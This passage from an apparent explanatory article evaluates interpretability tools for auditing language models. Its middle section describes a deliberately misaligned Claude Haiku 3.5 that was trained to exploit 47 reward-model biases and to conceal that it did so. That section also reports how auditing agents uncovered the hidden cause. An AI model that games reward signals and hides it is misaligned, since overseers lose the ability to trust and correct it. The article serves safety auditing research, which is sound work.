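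The method only works if the right answer is on the list. The probabilities of the listed candidates always add up to one, so an oracle has to divide its probability among them even when it has no useful information. An auditor could include a few options that are certainly wrong and check how much probability they receive.

When an answer has to be free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question 20 times with some randomness and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Ten samples gave most of the benefit. How closely that share matches the real accuracy depends on the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for one oracle to 2.0 for another, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it. With more known answers, rescaling the probability of a single answer worked about as well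 and took much less computation.

Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one example, the Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

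The study covers four oracles, all trained with the same recipe, and a single kind of secret. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates and no examples with known answers. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which answers to check by hand first. Neither agreement among samples nor repetition across tokens can reveal that an answer is one the decoder gives by default.

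### Testing the tool in a complete audit

Researchers can test whether explanations, taken together, help someone reach the right conclusion about a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it did so.

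An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model and wrote a report. It won if it discovered the common cause, which was that the model knows about the biases and exploits them. Agents without access to training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found an explanation that described this as a known bias of reward models.

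This is a clear improvement, but the agents with NLAs still failed more than 80% of the time. The NLAs helped them find the common cause but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well and an NLA added nothing. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which may have helped the agents with NLAs. They calibrated the new rule on 22 hand-graded reports and left it unchanged for all the runs.

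Both halves of the NLA in this test started as copies of the misaligned model, which removes most of the mismatch that arises when a decoder for one version of a model has to explain another. The result therefore doesn't show how well an auditor would do with an NLA built for the original Haiku 3.5. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that reuse without retraining often works after light fine-tuning, but the misaligned model had gone through several stages of training on a much broader set of behaviours.

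Starting from the misaligned model also gave the NLA that model's knowledge. The NLA's training data never mentioned the Oxford study, yet some explanations named it, even for a prompt as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The activation may have contained the name, or it may have contained only something about flattering a grader, and the decoder may have added the study from its own weights, which were trained on the same invented documents. The difference matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, since the two models share that knowledge. But the uncertainty makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA was reading the activation. Training a second NLA from the original Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two possibilities.

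The layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward models, which connects them.

### Does the explanation predict what the model will do?

The benefit disappeared when the behaviour was not planted. Karvonen and colleagues used the prompt edits from *Would This Change Your Answer?*, such as renaming "max" and "min" in code, both to train models and to test tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated how likely a particular edit was to change the model's behaviour. In some runs, it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

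None of the three tools improved the predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. This held when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night improving each tool's prompts and settings. The tools changed some answers, but the cases where they misled offset the cases where they helped.

Part of the reason is that, although the NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, it described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The predictor therefore had to infer the cause from ideas that appeared together. Tools for reading activations may do better on planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning makes one subject unusually prominent.

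If an explanation suggests a cause and the auditor can run the model, editing the prompt tests that cause more directly. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that fully investigating one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs one to two dollars.

### A checklist

1. Find out which version of the model the decoder was built from. If it differs from the one under examination, measure the activation shift on prompts about the subject of the audit.
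2. Ask for the same answer from a model that sees only the transcript, and from the decoder without an activation. If either gives the same answer, the activation has added no evidence.
3. List the possible answers, if that is feasible, and have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, ask at least ten times and count how often the answers agree. Ignore any confidence that the oracle states in words or numbers.
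4. Check every claim about the source text against that text, and give more weight to themes that recur across tokens than to single details.
5. If the explanation implies a cause, change the prompt and rerun the model. With an NLA, also edit the explanation and steer, using an unrelated edit of the same kind as a control.
6. Look for evidence that doesn't pass through the decoder, such as training data, an attribution graph or a probe.
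7. Use rates, such as how often explanations mention a test, only to compare conditions measured in the same way.
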